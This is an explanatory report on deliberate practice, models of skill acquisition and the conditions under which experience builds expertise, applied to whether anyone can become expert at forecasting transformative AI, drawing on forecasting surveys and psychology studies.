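# Expertise as practised skill, and whether anyone can acquire it in forecasting transformative AI

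## The idea that expertise is trained performance, and why AI forecasts put it under strain

Expertise is the knowledge or skill that distinguishes specialists in a field from everyone else. Psychologists have studied it in chess players, musicians, doctors, firefighters and athletes, and many of them have concluded that people acquire it largely through practice, in which they make an attempt, find out how it went, adjust, and try again. This view is hard to apply to forecasters of advanced AI. Governments, companies and funders want to know when AI might transform society and what would follow. But no such transformation has happened yet, and it may happen only once, so it is unclear how anyone could have practised judging it.

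### Experts as people who do better

On the performance account, an expert is someone who reliably does better than others at the tasks of a field, whatever their credentials. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, who did much to establish this view, points in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* to chess masters, who almost always beat recreational players in tournaments, and to medical specialists, who diagnose diseases correctly far more often than advanced students do. According to Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016), researchers in this tradition measure people's performance on standardised tasks rather than relying on degrees or colleagues' ratings.

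Researchers who define expertise as superior performance have a practical reason for insisting on results. Ericsson notes that people whose peers regard them as experts sometimes do no better than novices at the central work of their field, and his examples include forecasting, picking stocks and treating psychotherapy patients. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars but whose predictions bear no relation to events. Researchers also require that superior performance be reproducible, since almost anyone can make a handful of good calls by luck.

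Some philosophers instead define expertise by knowledge. Goldman (2016), in *Expertise*, agrees that reputation does not make someone an expert, but proposes that an expert on matters of fact has many more true beliefs, and fewer false ones, than most people. In *Expertise and Performance*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson contrasts such truth-based accounts with performance accounts, whose defenders grant that pilots and surgeons know many facts but still treat practice as more fundamental.

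The disagreement matters little in surgery, because a hospital can check how the patients fared, but it matters a great deal for AI. Goldman accepts that we may be unable to tell whether someone was an expert until decades or even centuries after their death, because it can take that long to learn which of their beliefs were true. So someone alive today might hold the right beliefs about AI in 2040 and be an expert on Goldman's account, even though nobody can identify them as one, whereas on the performance account that person has not yet demonstrated any expertise.

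### The practice loop, and a forecast that lacks one

A tennis player tries a lob over an opponent at the net. Within seconds the ball has landed in, or gone long, or come back as a smash. The player hits the next one higher, or waits for the opponent to come closer. After some hundreds of these the player has learned when a lob works, which is Larrick and Feiler's own example of how athletes learn. This is a practice loop: an attempt, a look at how it turned out, a correction, and another attempt. (Deliberate practice is a more demanding form, in which the exercises target a specific weakness.)

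Suppose that at the end of 2026 somebody gives a 40% chance to the forecast "AI automates most research by 2035". The forecast takes a minute to make, but the outcome may take nine years, close to the ten that psychologists often quote for reaching the top in chess or music. The forecaster then has one result, and even that may be in dispute, since "most research" could mean most of the hours, most of the papers or most of the discoveries. If AI does come to do most research, the forecaster can't apply the lesson to another attempt, because nobody will need to forecast that event again and the next forecasts will concern a very different world.

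Forecasters revise their estimates before the outcome is known. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, is one of a planned series of revisions to a model that forecasts the dates of milestones such as the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update reports slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence, based on new evidence and better modelling. Revising is sensible, but it is only part of practice. The milestone's date is still unknown, so the forecasters cannot yet use it to check their earlier judgment.

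A further problem is that forecasts of what would follow from automated research can't be checked against an outcome if the condition they depend on never occurs. *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, describes a pilot survey conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, predicted how far progress would speed up and what society would experience if certain hypothetical conditions held.

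People can also learn from what others have tried. Larrick and Feiler observe that nobody has to taste mushrooms to find out which ones are poisonous, because earlier generations already tasted them. But this helps only where there are earlier cases, and there are very few for changes on the scale of transformative AI.

### What forecasters of transformative AI have to judge

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave that rough version and then a more detailed one, which any of these would satisfy:

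- AI able to do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- AI able to do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people;
- a technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

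The definition concerns effects, so an AI could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. It also leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it, as Karnofsky admits. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews four definitions of the term and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encounter the short version misunderstand it. This matters for forecasting because two people can watch the same decade and disagree about whether transformative AI arrived.

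Karnofsky counts two transitions comparable to transformative AI in roughly 10,000 years. He associates questions like this, which involve long horizons and vague concepts, with developments that are nearly impossible to forecast. He still gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

"Forecasting transformative AI" covers at least three different kinds of judgment, and the prospects for practice differ greatly between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, includes all three. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey round from April and May 2026.

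Forecasts of near-term, measurable progress are the easiest to check. Panellists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in an earlier round, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after that survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. An expert who had said 14% could learn of the mistake almost at once and forecast differently in the next round,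 which provides at least the beginnings of a practice loop.

Forecasting the dates of major milestones is much harder to learn from. In the 2026 round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as an AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Most of these forecasters will wait a long time for an outcome, which panellists will decide by vote.

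*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) shows how inconsistent such dates can be. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, yet their dates are about 70 years apart. The forecast also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away when they were asked for a year, but 34 years away when they were asked for probabilities for fixed years. Perhaps people who had seen hundreds of their own milestone forecasts resolved would still contradict themselves like this, but nothing in these researchers' experience has forced them to notice it.

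Forecasts of AI's long-run consequences will take the longest to check against outcomes. Panellists in the 2026 round assigned probabilities to different levels of technological importance for AI in 2040. On average, experts put 35% on a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, 24% on a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and 11% on a level comparable to the rise of humans itself. Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at everything, and the median answer was a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, which would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

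Someone who forecasts one aspect of AI correctly may still be wrong about another. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be correct. When factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades, though Sarma and colleagues warn that software spreads faster and past lags may not apply.

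### How forecasters get a score

A forecast can be scored only once it resolves, meaning that a known outcome settles the question. No outcome would settle "AI will change everything", but "An AI system will score above 50% on this test by 31 December" will resolve if somebody runs the test and everyone accepts the result.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time, whereas when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

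The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance. If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sixteen times as high. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 each time. If events the forecaster puts at 80% happen 80% of the time, those forecasts average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating them to 95% would worsen the average to about 0.18.

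All of this depends on having many questions. Suppose two forecasters both say 80%, but the events happen 80% of the time for one and only 60% for the other. A single event coming true gives us little reason to prefer either forecaster. Over fifty questions, the first can expect about 40 hits and the second about 30, a difference that chance will seldom obscure. One forecast about transformative AI, even if it resolved clearly, would therefore be little evidence of the forecaster's skill.

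### Knowing about AI without a record of forecasting it

An engineer who has trained large language models for a decade may know why they fail and what they cost to run without ever having made a probability forecast about AI that someone later scored. Grace and colleagues describe the researchers they surveyed as experts in AI research but not in AI forecasting. They still think that familiarity with the technology puts these researchers in a good position to make educated guesses, which seems fair. Knowledge can help on the performance account too, but finding out how much requires scoring people's forecasts.

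Superforecasters, by contrast, have shown skill at forecasting, but that skill may not extend to AI. For *ForecastBench* (2024), a test that compares AI systems with human forecasters, researchers recruited 39 superforecasters for their accuracy on geopolitical questions. Larrick and Feiler report that superior performance in one field generally transfers little to others. Sarma and colleagues conclude that there is no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh AI researchers against superforecasters on the arrival of general AI, because no forecast of it has ever resolved.

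The performance account requires experts to show reproducible success, but this doesn't rule out expertise on transformative AI just because its arrival is an event that happens once. A surgeon operates on a patient's first heart attack only once, and still gets better at treating heart attacks because the cases resemble each other. It is an open question whether anything a person can practise on resembles the arrival and consequences of transformative AI closely enough for the skill to carry over, and if so, for which of the three objects of judgment.

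This report starts with how psychologists think people build skill and when people learn from experience. It then covers real-world evidence from weather forecasting, where outcomes arrive every day, laboratory experiments on how late feedback affects learning, and tournament trials of whether training improves forecasters. Next come attempts closer to AI itself: tests that could reveal skill, scored forecasts since 2020, practice on technologies whose history is already known, and simulated crises. The last question, which evidence may not settle, is how much a judgment should count when the person making it has had no way to practise.

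## How deliberate practice and staged models say skill is built

People can do a job for years and remain well short of what they could achieve. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) cites typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved their work by 58% to 97% in 20 weeks once a bonus scheme rewarded them for it. Ericsson and his colleagues argued that experts owe their skill mainly to one demanding kind of practice, called deliberate practice, and that inborn talent has little direct effect, apart from traits such as height in some sports.

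### The Berlin violinists

Professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin named 14 violin students who might become international soloists, and 10 joined a study by Ericsson and colleagues. It compared these "best" violinists with 10 "good" ones from the same department and 10 from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and whose students would mostly become teachers. The groups were similar in age and sex, and their members had started playing at about eight on average.

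The students rated how much various activities improved their playing, kept a diary for a week, and estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the violin. Of the 30 students, 27 gave practising alone the top rating. They rated playing alone for fun much lower, although a listener would have trouble telling it from practice. During the diary week, the best and good groups practised alone for about 24 hours on average, and the future teachers for about 9.

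The best and good students were now practising equally hard, but the best had practised more before they arrived at the academy. By age 18 the best had practised alone for 7,410 hours on average, the good for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten middle-aged professionals from two leading Berlin orchestras recalled 7,336 hours, almost the same as the best students.

These totals rest on the students' memories of their childhoods. The students overestimated even their current practice, by about five hours a week compared with their diaries. The study also could not show whether practice had made the best students better or early success had encouraged them to practise more.

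The study is also the source of the claim that expertise takes 10,000 hours, which Malcolm Gladwell made famous in his book *Outliers*. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) reject the claim in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. They see no evidence that expertise takes a fixed number of hours, and they object that Gladwell counted public performances and ordinary work as practice.

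### What makes practice deliberate

Ericsson and colleagues took their conditions for effective practice from earlier research on learning. Learners have to pay attention and make an effort to improve. The task has to suit what they already know, so that they understand it after brief instruction. They also need immediate, informative feedback and have to repeat the same task or similar ones. According to the paper, even highly motivated people hardly improve without adequate feedback.

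Ordinary work seldom meets these conditions. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may see 5 to 15 pitches, of which one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter can swing at several hundred pitches that test it. People at work also tend to use methods they trust rather than experiment, because mistakes can have serious consequences. Ericsson later wrote that merely doing routine work proficiently may bring no further improvement.

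The teacher's job is to find a student's errors, choose exercises that correct them, and decide when the student is ready for something harder. A music student sees the teacher for only about an hour a week, so the student does most of the work alone between lessons. The student needs money, access to training and the will to keep going, and can sustain only a limited amount of effort. Ericsson and colleagues cite training studies that found essentially no benefit from practising more than four hours a day.

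Researchers who looked for the same thing outside music often could not find it, so Ericsson later distinguished three kinds of practice:

- Naive practice means simply doing the activity, such as playing tennis with friends or dealing with whatever comes up in a job.
- Purposeful practice means working alone towards specific improvements without an expert teacher, as serious chess and Scrabble players do.
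- Deliberate practice adds a teacher who knows which exercises work and fits them to the individual.

LessWrong's *Deliberate Practice*, a reference page on an online forum about reasoning, concludes that deliberate practice is possible only in highly developed fields, because only those have experienced teachers. It adds that many people use the term more loosely, for any practice guided by a theory of the skill, even if the theory is not well tested.

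### What practice changes in the person

On Ericsson's account, practice builds mental representations, which are the patterns and images in memory that let experts grasp a situation, plan a response and notice what went wrong. Ericsson and Harwell describe a music student who first forms an idea of how a piece should sound, then tries to produce that sound and listens for the difference. The next attempt aims to reduce that difference. As the student's ear improves, they hear smaller errors and gain finer control over their playing. At the next lesson, the teacher points out errors that the student still can't hear.

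Repetition achieves much less without a better method. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a classic experiment in which a college student practised memorising random digits for more than 200 hours and went from recalling 7 digits to 79. Ericsson and colleagues report that another participant in this line of research, who only rehearsed the digits, made minimal progress, while everyone who learned to connect the digits to things they already knew improved dramatically.

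Practice also changes what people pay attention to. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from written lists of visible features, or from a list followed by a photograph. Trainee doctors did better when they read the list first, presumably because it directed them to features they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than when they examined the photograph as they usually did, because they already knew where to look and the list included irrelevant features.

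A violinist can hear a wrong note at once, but a forecaster can detect only some errors before the outcome is known. Contradictions are among the errors a forecaster can detect, such as the 70-year gap between AI researchers' dates for two nearly identical milestones. A forecaster can learn to spot and remove contradictions, but making the dates agree doesn't show which was closer to the truth.

### From instructions to habit

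Other psychologists have described learning a skill as a series of stages. In the best-known version, from *Human Performance* (1967), Paul Fitts and Michael Posner set out three. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what the task requires, often by following instructions and talking themselves through the steps. They make many large mistakes. In the associative stage, they connect what they perceive with what they should do, drop the actions that fail, and become smoother and more consistent. In the autonomous stage, they perform the task quickly and with little attention, so they can think about something else.

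Larrick and Feiler use driving to illustrate the shift from conscious effort to habit. A beginner has to remember to check the blind spot before changing lanes, and stress or conversation can easily disrupt the sequence. After thousands of hours, the driver checks it without thinking. But those hours do not prepare anyone for a professional race, because ordinary driving never requires the skills that racing does.

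To reach the autonomous stage, a person has to repeat a task that stays much the same, so that actions that worked before keep working. In Ericsson's view, however, most people stop improving at this stage. Ericsson and Harwell argue that people learning everyday skills try to make them automatic within weeks or months to save effort, whereas experts keep refining their mental representations so that they can still control and correct what they do. If so, a forecaster who produces probabilities fluently may have stopped improving without becoming an expert.

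### The Dreyfus path to intuition

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer and mathematician, gave intuition a much larger role. Their model has five stages, which Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, summarise. The brothers' own example was again driving:

1. A novice follows rules that ignore the context, such as changing gear at a fixed speed.
2. An advanced beginner has met enough real situations to use signs that depend on context, such as the sound of the engine.
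3. A competent driver sets goals and plans consciously, deciding what matters on this particular bend and what to do about it.
4. A proficient driver senses at once that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to think about how to respond.
5. An expert senses the danger and eases off the accelerator without deliberating.

Instruction alone can make someone a novice, but every later stage requires experience with concrete situations. An expert's intuition therefore depends on having been through many situations like the current one.

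Gobet and Chassy accept that expert intuition is real. They cite an experiment in which a chess grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. But they think the Dreyfus model gets several things wrong. People do not always move from abstract rules towards concrete cases as they become experts. In physics, experts see the deep principle behind a problem, while beginners focus on surface details. There is little evidence for distinct stages, and people can be expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. The Dreyfus brothers also held that no program relying on search could match human experts in complex activities such as chess, but Deep Blue, which relied on search, later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Research on the brain suggests that perception happens in steps, in specialised modules,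 whereas the brothers believed that experts take in a situation as a whole.

Gobet and Chassy's most important objection for forecasting is that the Dreyfus model neglects analysis. The Dreyfus brothers described a chess master who held his own against a slightly weaker player while adding up numbers read aloud to him, and took this as evidence that experts can play well without time to think. Gobet and Chassy reply that in larger, controlled experiments such distractions substantially reduced the quality of players' moves, and that players also get worse when they have less time. Intuition still matters a great deal, since players' results at about five seconds a move share 81% of their variance with their ratings in ordinary chess, where they have about three minutes a move.

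The argument continued in the *Journal of Expertise*. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) objected that the model never denied that experts analyse, since its claim that they don't solve problems or make decisions applied only "when things are proceeding normally". Gobet (2018) answered that his short description of the model had been fair. So even on the defenders' reading, experts have to work things out in abnormal situations, and forecasters of transformative AI are in one from the start. They also lack the fixed rules that a chess player can rely on when analysing a strange position, and have to guess which of the old rules about research, investment or politics will still hold.

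### How much practice explains

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants and found that practice accounted for 12% of the variance in performance between people, though the figure differed widely between fields. If practice explained nearly all of the differences in performance, the figure would be close to 100%.

| Field | Variance explained by practice | Results pooled | Participants |
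|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 11 | 1,291 |
| Music | 21% | 28 | 1,259 |
| Sports | 18% | 60 | 2,633 |
| Education | 4% | 51 | 5,631 |
| Professions | under 1% | 7 | 321 |

The same researchers published a *Corrigendum* in 2018, and later papers cite slightly higher figures, of 14% overall and 23% for music.

Very little evidence supports the figure for professions, though it looks discouraging for anyone who hopes to become an expert forecaster through practice. It comes from seven results on computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. With so few people in such different jobs, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Macnamara and colleagues also suggest that deliberate practice may be less well defined in professions than in music or chess.

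Their finding about predictability is probably more relevant to forecasting. Practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and only 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. The share also depended on how researchers measured practice. It was 20% when they interviewed people about the past, as in the Berlin study, but 5% when people or computers logged the hours at the time.

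Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, then repeated the violinist study in Cleveland, with 13 students in each of three groups. The interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know there were groups. By age 18 the best violinists had practised alone for an average of 8,224 hours, the good ones for 9,844 and the less accomplished ones for 4,558. The difference between the best and the good violinists could easily be due to chance. Practice explained 26% of the variance, compared with 48% in Berlin. One of the best students had practised for fewer than 4,000 hours by age 18, and one of the good students for more than 21,000.

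Macnamara and Maitra studied only thirty-nine students, and they note that these students may have been more advanced than the Berlin ones, in which case practice might matter less at the very top. Still, their study guarded against bias better than the original did. It supports the idea that accomplished violinists have practised much more than less accomplished ones, but not that the best have practised more than the good.

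### Ericsson's reply

Ericsson's main answer was that the critics had counted hours that were not deliberate practice. Ericsson (2016) objected that a related analysis of sports by Macnamara and others had included group activities, play, competitions and even watching games on television. Ericsson and Harwell went back to the 2014 analysis and kept only the results that met their criteria for purposeful or deliberate practice and for reproducible performance. In those results, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after a correction for errors in measuring practice and performance. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size*, a later paper in *Current Psychology*, similarly objects that many of the pooled studies did not measure individualised practice.

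The jump from 29% to 61% depends heavily on how unreliable the measurements were. Macnamara and colleagues had illustrated the same correction with a reliability of 0.8 for both practice and performance, where 1 means no measurement error, which would raise 29% to about 45%. That is a large effect, but more than half of the differences between people would still come from other causes, such as intelligence, working memory or the age at which they started.

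The reply also depends on a definition that has shifted. Hambrick and colleagues collected Ericsson's descriptions of deliberate practice since 1993 and found that some require a teacher to design it while others let performers design it themselves. Macnamara and Maitra note that Ericsson co-wrote a study of Scrabble players that described their training as the best match for deliberate practice, then later rejected the same study from the meta-analysis because the training did not meet the definition. The Berlin study itself collected reports of solitary practice without checking whether a teacher had designed the exercises.

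The Cleveland violinists told Macnamara and Maitra that practice designed by a teacher was slightly less useful than practising alone. Teacher-designed practice also explained no more of the variance (23% compared with 26%). We can infer little from this about fields where people have no teacher to learn from, because these students had each had about five violin teachers and had been taking lessons since they were about six. When they designed their own exercises, they could draw on everything their teachers had shown them.

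Both sides agree that training can greatly improve a person's performance. As Hambrick and colleagues point out, they disagree about how far practice explains why one person is better than another. Chess players in one study needed anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours to become masters, though even the fastest needed thousands. The low percentages in the meta-analysis are therefore a reason not to treat ten years spent thinking about AI as proof of skill, but they are no reason to think that forecasters can't improve.

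### Forecasting as a field without a conservatory

Ericsson and Harwell say deliberate practice requires a qualified teacher, a goal the student can picture, an exercise that gives immediate feedback, and the chance to try again. Forecasting transformative AI falls short on all four. Teachers can explain probability or how to find comparable past cases, but none has former students who have correctly forecast such a transformation. Nobody can picture the right answer in advance the way a violinist can imagine a sonata, and the outcome comes too late to guide the next attempt.

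Purposeful practice is more realistic, and some people are trying it. In February and March 2026, LessWrong listed an invitation to a group for people who wanted to get good at forecasting that year, a "Forecasting Dojo" meetup, and a walkthrough with a professional forecaster from Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions. People who practise this way can set goals, compare their reasoning and learn from questions that resolve soon. But without a good teacher, they can settle into bad habits that bring small gains at first and hold them back later, which is a risk of purposeful practice in general, according to LessWrong's reference page.

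A training method may still be developed. Violin teaching took centuries to develop, but other fields have moved faster. The winning speed at the world typing championship rose from 82 words a minute in 1904 to 147 in 1923, and Ericsson and colleagues attribute gains like this largely to longer, more intense and better-organised training. Typists could time themselves, though, and find out within minutes whether a new technique helped. Forecasters can run similar comparisons on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

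Neither deliberate practice nor the staged models can settle whether skill on those questions would carry over to transformative AI. A violin teacher who assigns scales has watched earlier students go on to concertos, but there are no comparable earlier cases for forecasting transformative AI.

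## When experience teaches, and how AI forecasting measures up

Twentieth-century researchers on judgment and decision-making kept finding experts who made flawed decisions, while cognitive scientists kept finding experts who outperformed novices in nearly every respect. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups were right about the people they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge human behaviour, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the objects of study stay the same. Shanteau argued that an expert needs a suitable task as well as knowledge, the right temperament, mental skill and good strategies.

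### Tasks that suit experts

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein list the occupations in Shanteau's review. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors had real expertise. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud.

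Shanteau looked for features of the tasks that could explain the difference. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, who applied these features to AI, set them out in two columns:

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
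| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree on what they are looking at |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only |
| Problem splits into parts | Problem does not split into parts |
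| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

The list doesn't weight the features, and many of them occur together, so it is hard to tell which matter most. Weather forecasters do very well although the atmosphere is always changing, presumably because weather is fairly predictable and they see the result every day. That suggests a changing subject is less of a handicap than missing feedback. Shanteau's emphasis on the task also fits *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), a study of temperature and rain forecasts that found much greater differences between tasks than between forecasters.

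### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, concentrated on the quality of feedback. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002), he calls a learning environment kind if people get accurate, timely feedback and wicked if feedback is missing or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can become confident in judgments that are quite wrong.

Hogarth's example is a New York physician in the early twentieth century, known for diagnosing typhoid at an early stage. He felt patients' tongues, predicted the disease, and was always right. But he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them typhoid, and every new case looked like further proof of his skill.

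Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, later gave a more exact account. They distinguish the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error. Suppose a manager has learned from past employees how well a test predicts performance in a job. The lesson could mislead the manager in several ways:

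- The company never hired people with low scores, so the manager has only seen how high scorers perform.
- The local university has lowered its standards, so the strongest kind of candidate no longer applies, and the manager doesn't know.
- The people the company hired had excellent mentors, who deserve some of the credit for their performance.
- The manager was really going by something irrelevant, such as looks.

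More experience doesn't necessarily correct mistakes like these. After hiring another hundred high scorers, the manager still knows nothing about the low scorers.

Forecasters of transformative AI have similar problems. They learn from years in which human researchers largely set the pace of progress, but they want to predict a period in which AI sets it. Hogarth and colleagues count predictions beyond the range of past data as a wicked case. Forecasts can also change what happens. If a warning persuades governments to prevent a catastrophe, the forecaster will appear to have been wrong, which is the typhoid physician's problem in reverse. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, so people can only look back on predictions of extinction that failed. That doesn't make such predictions more credible.

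A changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. By that standard, steady trends in AI are learnable for as long as they last.

### A regular world and a chance to learn it

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they started working together. Kahneman had learned to distrust intuition while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He remained sure that he could tell how each candidate would perform even after figures from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out, and acted on it if they saw no problem. This worked well because they had seen so many fires.

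Kahneman and Klein ended up agreeing that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory and the pattern supplies an answer. A person can develop this skill only if the environment contains signs that reliably predict what happens next, which the two call validity, and the person gets enough practice and feedback to learn those signs. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect infections before blood tests do, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage may have useful signs around them, but they have had no chance to learn what those signs mean.

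Good feedback can't make up for a lack of validity. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, give the example of roulette. Players find out within seconds whether they were right and can play thousands of times, but a fair wheel has no pattern to learn. Uncertainty is less of an obstacle. Poker players don't know which card is coming, but they can learn which bets pay off over many hands, so Kahneman and Klein class poker as a high-validity environment.

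Kahneman and Klein put the validity of long-term political forecasts at approximately zero. Their main evidence is a study by the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which educated, experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at making long-term forecasts of political events. They conclude that large-scale history is too complex to forecast, and ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

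This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Tetlock's results show that experience hadn't helped these experts. The events may have been unpredictable, or the experts may have had too little feedback to learn how to predict them. Kahneman and Klein themselves say that formulas sometimes beat chance when the signs are weak, because a formula uses them consistently. AI also differs from politics because it depends partly on computing power, whose growth followed a fairly steady trend for decades. But wars, regulation and investors' mood affect AI too, and they probably matter more the further ahead one looks.

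Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply to intuitive judgments, which come to mind without explicit reasoning. A forecaster who builds a model of AI progress and publishes the working is reasoning explicitly, and other people can check the assumptions. So even if the forecast fails the two conditions, that doesn't settle how much weight it deserves. Formulas have a good record in general. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas did better than human judges in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

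But a formula also has demanding requirements. According to Kahneman and Klein, these include a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Anyone modelling when AI will transform society has very few similar cases, so must choose many of the model's numbers by judgment.

People with a good record on some questions may also become overconfident about others. Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Intelligence analysts, for instance, may get ample feedback on their short-term judgments but only late, rare and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. Their short-term successes can make them too confident about the long term. Somebody who has learned to forecast next year's AI systems could easily make the same mistake about the 2040s,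 and they would not sense it, because sound and unsound intuitions feel the same.

### Ninety-five predictions of when AI will arrive

Armstrong and Sotala applied Shanteau's list to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. The only feature they found clearly in the predictors' favour was that people expect errors. They thought the most serious problem was that most experts would never receive feedback on their predictions. Experts could improve their chances, they thought, by breaking the question into parts, building models, making interim predictions or training on related tasks with feedback. Surprisingly many had done none of these things, and some had simply relied on feeling.

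Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that takes hard work and money from progress that takes new ideas. People predict the first kind fairly well. Release dates for video games, for example, are often too optimistic but seldom absurd. New ideas are much harder to predict, and mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will solve a major problem. One example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. In 2012 they inferred from its age that a proof was probably not imminent. They complained that people who predicted AI from the growth of computing power often failed to show that AI needed no new ideas.

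They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the Singularity Institute, a research organisation. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.

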